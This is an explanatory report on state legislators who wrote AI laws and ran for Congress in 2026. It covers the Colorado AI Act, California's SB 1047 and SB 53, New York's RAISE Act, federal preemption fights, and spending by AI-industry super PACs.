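# Authors of State AI Laws in the 2026 US Congressional Races

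## Which authors of state AI laws ran for Congress, and what happened?

Three Democratic state legislators who had written broad laws on artificial intelligence ran for the US House in 2026, and two of them won. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California won seats in the general election on 3 November. Alex Bores of New York lost the Democratic primary on 23 June.

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, so many of the binding American rules come from state laws that set duties for those who develop or use AI. Rutinel was a lead sponsor of the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Wiener wrote SB 53, a 2025 California law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. California's governor had vetoed an earlier Wiener bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Bores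 sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety, in the State Assembly.

| Candidate | State law | Seat | Type of contest | Main opponent | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), 2024 | Colorado's 8th District | General election, Democrat against Republican | Gabe Evans (R), incumbent | Won, 55.5% to 40.6% | 3 November 2026 |
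| Scott Wiener (D) | SB 53, 2025 | California's 11th District | General election between two Democrats | Connie Chan (D) | Won; Chan conceded the next day | 3 November 2026 |
| Alex Bores (D) | RAISE Act, 2025 | New York's 12th District | Democratic primary | Micah Lasher (D) | Lost | 23 June 2026 |

Rutinel beat Evans by almost 15 points, with 160,955 votes to 117,709, and a Libertarian took the remaining 3.9%. *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (Doerfler, 2026), a local public radio report, rightly calls the win decisive. Evans had held the seat for one term, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Manny Rutinel wins election to U.S. House in Colorado's 8th Congressional* (2026). Rutinel had won the Democratic primary in June with 62.8% of the vote.

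San Francisco's contest was closer. *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) calls it a tight race. Chan, who sits on the city's Board of Supervisors, conceded to Wiener on Wednesday 4 November, according to *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026). Wiener succeeds Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, in January.

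Bores lost to Lasher, a colleague in the State Assembly. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman who held the seat, had endorsed Lasher. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, also ran. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that many observers had treated Bores's run as a sign of where Democratic voters stand on AI.

### Who counts as an author of a state AI law

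This section covers candidates who were lead sponsors of a broad state AI law and ran for the US House or Senate in 2026. A lead sponsor is the legislator who carries a bill through one chamber, so a law usually has at least two. A broad law applies to many industries or covers general-purpose models, so a ban on one practice, such as faked campaign videos, would not qualify.

Few people could qualify, and the signatories of a September 2026 joint statement, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), are a useful list to check. They were Bores, Wiener, New York state senator Andrew Gounardes, and Illinois legislators Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen. Only Bores and Wiener appear to have run for Congress that year. Rutinel did not sign; Colorado's law deals with discrimination, and the statement was about AI companies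 racing to build more powerful systems.

Many other candidates talked about AI without having written a law on it. In February, Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) grouped Bores with Mallory McMorrow, who was running for the Senate in Michigan, and Evan Turnage, who was challenging the long-serving Representative Bennie Thompson in Mississippi. McMorrow proposed to stop chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals, and Turnage campaigned on how government should regulate AI. Both were promising future rules, while Bores, Rutinel and Wiener had already written statutes that voters and companies that disliked the laws could examine.

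No Republican appears to meet the test either. Republican state legislators have defended state AI laws, sometimes against their own party's leaders in Washington, but the three races don't show how someone who wrote such a law would do in a Republican primary.

### Primaries, general elections and outside money

Americans usually elect a member of the House in two rounds. Voters choose each party's nominee in the primary, then every registered voter in the district can choose among the nominees in the November general election. New York's primaries are closed, so only registered members of a party can vote in its primary. Where one party dominates a district, its primary in effect determines who wins the seat, so NOTUS described Lasher as on a path to Congress once he had the Democratic nomination.

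California, by contrast, uses a top-two primary, in which candidates of all parties compete on one ballot and the two with the most votes advance to the November election, whatever their party. In a city as Democratic as San Francisco, both can be Democrats, as Wiener and Chan were. Republicans and independents could vote in their race, but voters could not use party to choose between the two candidates.

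Colorado's 8th District had the kind of race that decides control of the House. The Cook Political Report, which compares each district's voting with the country's, rates the 8th as exactly even and Wiener's district as 36 points more Democratic than the nation. The three men's combined record of two wins and one loss doesn't reflect how different their electorates were. One faced New York Democrats, another faced all voters in a heavily Democratic city district, and the third faced a district split between the parties.

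Outside groups spent heavily in these contests, and the law treats their money differently from a candidate's own. In the 2025–26 election cycle, an individual could give a House candidate no more than $3,500 per election. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Its spending to support or oppose a candidate, such as on television advertisements or leaflets, is called an independent expenditure. Some nonprofit organisations make these too.

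News reports blur the distinction between giving money to a campaign and spending money to support it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an interview that Wiener gave to *MIT Technology Review*, reports that his campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, part of a network that backs candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. A nonprofit cannot legally give a congressional campaign that much, so the group must have spent the money itself on advertising and other work, and Wiener could neither direct the money nor return it. Leading the Future, a super PAC network backed by technology investors and executives, was on the other side and wants light regulation and a single set of national rules.

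### Why a seat in Congress matters to state AI laws

These groups cared about House races because of that national rulebook. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called federal preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find that a federal scheme preempts a state rule by implication, because the rule gets in its way. A preemption clause can set a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, which every state must meet but may exceed. A low enough ceiling would undo much of what Rutinel, Wiener and Bores had passed.

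House Republicans tried the bluntest version first. In May 2025, the Energy and Commerce Committee added to a large budget bill a ten-year ban on states enforcing any law or regulation on AI and automated decision-making systems, without proposing federal rules to replace them. Forty state and territorial attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in opposition. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress not to prohibit* (2025) gives their central argument that states had acted because Congress had not, and that the ban would leave AI unregulated at any level. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Despite the lopsided vote, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes weeks of intense debate beforehand.

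The idea returned within five months, when House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, according to Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" to replace what he called a patchwork of 50 state regimes. The argument for a single standard is that it would spare companies that sell one model everywhere the cost of following every state's rules at once. But some Republicans saw value in letting states respond quickly to new risks, and by early December the leadership was looking for another way to pass preemption, according to Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

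Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. But a president cannot repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, raised this objection to each federal move over the next year. In March 2026 the White House in effect conceded the point by sending Congress a legislative framework. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026) reported that the framework asked lawmakers to preempt state laws on the liability of AI developers and to avoid creating a new regulator.

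Colorado's law came under the most direct pressure. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relied mainly on giving people notice and that, in EPIC's view, dropped important safety and testing requirements. The timing alone does not show how much the lawsuits contributed to the change. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast wrote at the end of November that the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year had been an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement,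 none of which is a statute.

The serious legislative effort was bipartisan. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the wording could override state laws on frontier developers, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Within two weeks, 203 legislators from 42 states had signed a letter against the provision, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, organised the letter with Louis Blessing, a Republican state senator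 from Ohio. Jung (2026) concluded from the whole sequence, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that preemption would need votes from both parties, and the record up to then supports this.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their text and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits, and incident reporting. It would not affect general law, rules for businesses that only use AI, or protections for minors. The bill would override much less state law than the ten-year ban, but it directly affects SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, objected that states would lose their powers at once, while the private market of safety assessors on which the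 bill relied would take years to build.

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published an outline that made the federal bill a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum. More protective state laws would stand, and weaker ones would be overridden. It was still unclear who would decide whether a state law was more protective. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that separate Senate negotiations between Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune had seemed close to producing a safety bill in September. California had meanwhile enacted two more AI safety laws, on independent verification and on auditors.

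Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027 (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so broad preemption can no longer pass on Republican votes alone. Strict federal regulation would also be hard to enact, because Trump can veto it and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as an opening for light-touch rules. If neither side compromises, the state laws stay in force and the dispute over them moves to the courts.

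Rutinel and Wiener will have two of the House's 435 votes, but a new member with a speciality can do more through committees and drafting bills than through floor votes. Wiener has said he would seek a place on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one. He opposes broad preemption because he sees states as laboratories for policy. He also wants Congress to go much further than California has. Lotz reports that he called for action within the new Congress's first 100 days, including a federal regulator, a cap on the computing power used for AI research and training, and a block on AI systems that improve themselves until strong guardrails exist. Wiener told *MIT Technology Review* that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the chances of Congress regulating AI.

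## What did the laws they wrote require?

Colorado's law dealt with unfair decisions about individuals, such as an AI tool rejecting older job applicants more often than younger ones. It would have reached many ordinary businesses, because it applied to anyone who used AI to make important decisions about people. California's and New York's laws on frontier models deal with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They apply to the few companies that train the largest models, whatever their customers use the models for.

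SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the only one of these laws in force during the campaigns. Colorado never enforced the law that Rutinel sponsored. Its replacement and Bores's RAISE Act both take effect on 1 January 2027, so voters had not seen how Rutinel's or Bores's law worked in practice.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Enforcement | Status at the November election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
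| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Developers and users of AI in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Take reasonable care against discrimination, assess risks, inform people, allow appeals | Attorney general | Replaced, never enforced |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Developers and users of automated tools in similar decisions | Inform people, explain adverse decisions, correct data, offer human review | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem | Starts 1 January 2027 |
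| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, outside audits | Attorney general | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers, with most duties on those with over $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans and reports, report incidents | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Broadly the same companies as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Attorney general and a new state office, up to $1 million per violation | Starts 1 January 2027 |

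### The Colorado AI Act of 2024

Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat who is now state Senate majority leader, introduced SB 24-205 in the Colorado Senate on 10 April 2024. Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel were its lead sponsors in the House, which received the bill on 3 May and passed it five days later by 41 votes to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Westword's *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado’s Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026) describes Rodriguez as the law's architect, and he has a better claim than Rutinel to be its author. Governor Polis signed the bill on 17 May despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

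The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was, as signed, mainly about "high-risk" systems, and most of its requirements applied to them. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident's education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the result. The law distinguished developers, who build or substantially modify a system, from deployers, who use it.

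If a Denver employer with 400 staff had bought software to score job applications and interviewed only applicants with high scores, the software would have been a high-risk system because its scores could change who got a job. The employer would have been its deployer.

The developer would have had to give the employer a summary of the training data, a list of the software's known limitations, and a description of how it had tested for discrimination. It would also have had to publish a summary on its website of the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If it found that the software had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of.

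The employer would have had more to do. The law required it to have a risk management programme that was reasonable for its size, judged against a recognised standard such as the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It had to complete an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, data, performance and risk of discrimination, and repeat it every year and after any substantial modification. It also had to review separately each year whether the software was discriminating. It had to tell applicants about the software before the decision, and give those it rejected the main reasons, including how far the software had contributed and where its data came from. Rejected applicants could correct wrong personal data and appeal, with a human reviewing the decision if technically feasible.

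Suppose the yearly review showed that the software gave older applicants lower scores because it marked down long careers. The law covered unlawful "differential treatment or impact", so this would have counted even though nobody intended it. The employer's duty was to use reasonable care, so the bad result alone would not have put it in breach of the AI law. If it had followed all the steps, it would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could have tried to rebut that. The employer would still have had to report the discrimination within 90 days, and could still have faced a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

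An employer with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and the website statement if it did not train the software on its own data, used it as the developer intended, and made the developer's impact assessment available. It still had to use reasonable care, notify applicants and hear appeals. A separate rule required businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious.

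Only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice, for which state law allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A company had a defence if it found and fixed the violation through its own testing, user feedback or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework.

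Many descriptions of the law call it the first of its kind. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) calls Colorado the first state to pass comprehensive AI regulations. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says more cautiously that the act "was billed as" the first, and Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, calls it "one of the first". Colorado's law was the first if "comprehensive" means a duty to prevent discrimination across many industries, but other AI laws came before it. Utah had passed a law on disclosing the use of generative AI two months earlier, and New York City had required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023.

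### How Colorado replaced it

Businesses argued that the law went too far and would hurt innovation and eliminate jobs, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules*. Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, who would have enforced the law, also criticized it. In a September 2025 speech, *Towards Effective AI Governance*, he objected that it burdened companies, including small ones, that merely used AI in software with little risk of harm. He wanted more emphasis on testing and transparency by developers, and thought the law did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk uses.

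Weiser's point about small companies has some force, because their exemption was partial and had several conditions. His point about risk is weaker, because the law excluded narrow procedural tasks and exempted tools such as spell-checkers and spreadsheets unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. But "substantial factor" could cover any AI output that helped with a decision and might have changed it, so a business could not easily be sure that a minor tool was outside the law.

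Weiser also questioned whether AI was the right target. He noted that Citigroup had used tools without AI that discriminated against Armenian American credit applicants because of their surnames. A law limited to AI could miss a case like that.

The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators tried to amend it in the regular 2025 session and again in a special session, but could not agree with business groups on the changes, so they postponed the start date to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a working group of industry representatives and consumer advocates, which released a draft replacement in March 2026.

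In April the federal lawsuit put the original law on hold. Westword reports that Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, while *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April. Both can be true because a court can turn such an agreement into an order. Neither account describes a ruling on whether the law was valid.

On 1 May, Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 to replace the Colorado AI Act, which Rutinel had helped to pass. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Rutinel, who ran in November, and Titone both voted for it, according to the roll call reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*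 (2026), also lists both as co-sponsors, though neither was a lead sponsor this time.

Under the new law, the Denver employer no longer has to run a risk programme, complete impact assessments, check each year for discrimination or meet a general duty of reasonable care. It must tell applicants that it uses the software, and a prominent notice on its careers page could be enough. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then ask for the name of the software and the kinds of personal data it used, correct factual errors, and request a human review.

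The new law strengthens the right to human review by requiring that the reviewer have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and not simply defer to the software. But it also weakens the right, because the employer need only offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", while the old law required one wherever it was technically feasible. Applicants can demand corrections of facts, but not of predictions or opinions, including the score itself.

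Other parts of the old law survived. Developers must still document their products for customers. The list of important decisions is much the same, though it no longer includes legal services. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, but not if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

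The new law is broader in some respects. It covers automated tools that process personal data whether or not they use AI, which addresses Weiser's point about Citigroup. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that it applies to organisations of every size. Small employers have therefore lost their exemption, though the list of duties is now much shorter. The law also sets out how courts should divide the blame between developer and deployer when someone sues under existing discrimination law, and it voids any contract that makes one company cover the cost of the other's discrimination.

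Rodriguez told the press that the replacement "strikes an appropriate balance" between consumers and businesses. In committee, however, he said that he was not happy with it because it was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". He blamed "massive amounts of money" from technology companies and the Trump administration's opposition to regulating AI. The compromise also had other supporters. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, an advocacy group, had served on the working group and testified for the bill, telling legislators that all sides had made concessions. The lawsuit was another reason to act, because the sponsors expected a repeal to make it moot.

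The main provisions of SB 26-189 take effect on 1 January 2027, six months after the old law's revised start date. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the old law in the meantime, according to Lowenstein Sandler, and nobody else had the power to enforce it.

The dispute is now over the detailed rules, which the attorney general must adopt by the same date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the new obligations. Weiser's department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules in the same round of comments.

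### California's vetoed bill and its successor

Scott Wiener's first bill on frontier models, SB 1047, was much stricter than the one that became law. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance each year.

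The attorney general could have sued over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million.

Many technology companies and investors opposed the bill, arguing that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models and discourage them from releasing models openly. Nancy Pelosi, whose seat Wiener later won, also opposed it. Wiener replied that the bill mostly required large developers to run safety tests they had already promised to do.

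Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. Newsom was in effect asking for a law based on how people use AI. Colorado had just passed one, and businesses there were complaining that it covered too many companies.

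Newsom appointed a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have given Wiener the go-ahead to put the group's findings into his new bill, SB 53, which he amended in July. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

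SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies that train a model above that threshold must publish a transparency report when they release it and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, update it annually, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally.

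A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers. These include help with biological or chemical weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control, but not discrimination in hiring, however widespread.

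Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk and starts the planning process for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

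SB 53 requires each large company to write its own safety framework, and the state can penalise a company for failing to follow it. The law sets no safety standard of its own and has no general ban on releasing a dangerous model. It also does not require a shutdown ability or an outside audit. Steptoe, a law firm, lists the "kill switch" and third-party audits among the earlier proposals left out of the law.

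Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which selects models by their size too. It would not cover a company that reached the same capabilities with less computing power. The burden on developers changed most between the two bills, which suggests that it mattered to Newsom at least as much as the threshold did. He presented SB 53 as a way to build public trust while innovation continued (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

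Industry groups criticised the law because they disliked having to meet separate requirements in each state. Critics who wanted stricter rules could point to the penalties, since $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters saw the law as a critical first step towards transparency. That defence looks better after 2026, when California addressed one of the law's gaps by passing its laws on independent verification and auditors.

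Of the three, SB 53 has the strongest claim to being first. Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation, and the Future of Privacy Forum agrees that no state had previously enacted a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. ZwillGen (2025) calls it "one of the first", but no state had an earlier law of this kind. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53, but New York's governor did not sign it until December.

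### New York's RAISE Act, before and after amendment

Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the state Senate. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. These developers had to write and publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

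That ban on deployment was the most important difference from California's law. A company that publishes a framework, follows it and reports honestly has done most of what SB 53 requires. The same company could still have violated the June version of RAISE by releasing a model that was too dangerous, and a court might have had to decide what risk was reasonable. Bores and Gounardes wanted that backstop, but to developers it meant liability under an untested standard.

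The technology industry pressed Governor Kathy Hochul for changes to the bill, while its sponsors wanted stronger guardrails, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul negotiated a compromise with the sponsors and signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that the legislature will amend it in the new year. Hochul set out the agreed changes in an approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces. The amending bill appeared on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

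As a result, descriptions of "the RAISE Act" can refer to quite different texts. For three months the enacted statute still had the old thresholds, while lawyers were already advising clients on the agreed version. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), for example, analyses the law with amendments that the legislature had not yet passed.

The amended law takes much of its text from California, including SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the new maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. The law no longer bans deploying models with an unreasonable risk. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations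 (RAISE Act)* (2026), it also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

New York kept some rules that are tougher than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, to oversee frontier developers, who pay for it. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that this office and the attorney general can each enforce parts of the law. A permanent office could build expertise that the attorney general's lawyers may lack, though it will have little to enforce beyond publication and reporting requirements.

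Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendment as a substantial overhaul. The amendment at least partly addressed the industry's complaint about conflicting state rules, since a company that complies with SB 53 has now done most of the work of complying with New York's law. It also removed the part of Bores and Gounardes's bill that could have kept a model off the market. Bores argued when Hochul signed the bill that it had still raised the minimum standard for AI safety laws. That is accurate for incident reporting and oversight, but New York was the second state to regulate frontier models, and its law requires less than California's on whistleblowers.

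## Who paid for the outside campaigns, and what did they want?

Two networks of political groups paid for most of the outside campaigning about AI in 2026. Leading the Future got most of its money from technology investors and OpenAI's president, and wanted one national set of light rules that would override state laws. Public First received large donations from the AI company Anthropic and backed candidates who favoured stronger safeguards.

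| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| Leaders | Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt | Chris Stewart and Brad Carson |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Democratic super PAC | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican super PAC | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |

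The Intercept (2026) notes that the crypto industry's political groups also split into Republican and Democratic affiliates. This lets a network advertise in a Democratic primary under a name that voters don't associate with Republicans, and in a Republican primary under one they don't associate with Democrats.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started with more than $100 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the AI search company Perplexity helped launch it, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*. Gizmodo reports that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025, and the same amount to a super PAC that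 supports President Trump. Landymore (2026), *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, puts the total raised by late October 2026 at $140 million.

Public Citizen, a nonprofit that monitors corporate influence, counts $50.1 million in gifts to the network from technology and AI companies. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave almost exactly that amount, so it may well be the same money, attributed to their firm.

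Some reports describe the network as backed by OpenAI, which the company denies. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct Leading the Future. Deseret News also reports that OpenAI does not donate to political committees. But the company's president was one of the network's largest donors, and some OpenAI staff objected. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal Slack messages.

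Leading the Future doesn't present itself as an opponent of regulation. After New York's June primary, Vlasto said it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). When the network launched, Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, made the case in terms of international competition, writing that with the wrong policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", along with economic strength and national security, Fortune (2025) reported.

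A national framework could be strict or nearly empty, and it is unclear from Vlasto's statement which he wants. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws and supporters of the much narrower FRONTIER Act could both say they favour a national standard.

### Public First

Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, founded Public First. Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, is the ARI president who criticised the FRONTIER Act. Stewart, a Utah Republican who served on the House Intelligence Committee, told Deseret News that his concerns were privacy, protecting children, and testing models before release.

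Public First also wants federal rules. Stewart said its whole purpose was to advocate for guidance from the federal government, but he was "disappointed" when the White House stopped Utah from passing a bill that would have made AI developers disclose risks. The two networks therefore disagree mainly about how much a federal law should require and whether states should lose their powers before it exists.

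Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First in February 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. The company had tentatively supported an amended version of SB 1047 in 2024 and later endorsed other California AI bills. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's efforts to advance such laws, and that the spending fight might not have happened without them.

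### Choosing races and sending warnings

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. Sledge describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who want strict rules, and giving generously to allies and potential allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio.

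If a fund like this spends millions against one legislator who wrote an AI law, others may decide that writing a similar law isn't worth the risk. Kovacevich said that super PAC strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". In his view, Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that it would target them if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to know that they could count on its support. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) also describes the industry's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them.

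The campaign against Alex Bores makes more sense as a warning than as an attempt to change a vote in Congress. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the industry could not expect much friendlier votes on AI from him. However, Vlasto's public explanation was only about supporting allies.

A warning works only if other politicians believe the money did damage. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode sponsored SB 53, so Calvin had reason to play down the threat. His explanation also leaves out the millions Public First spent to help Bores.

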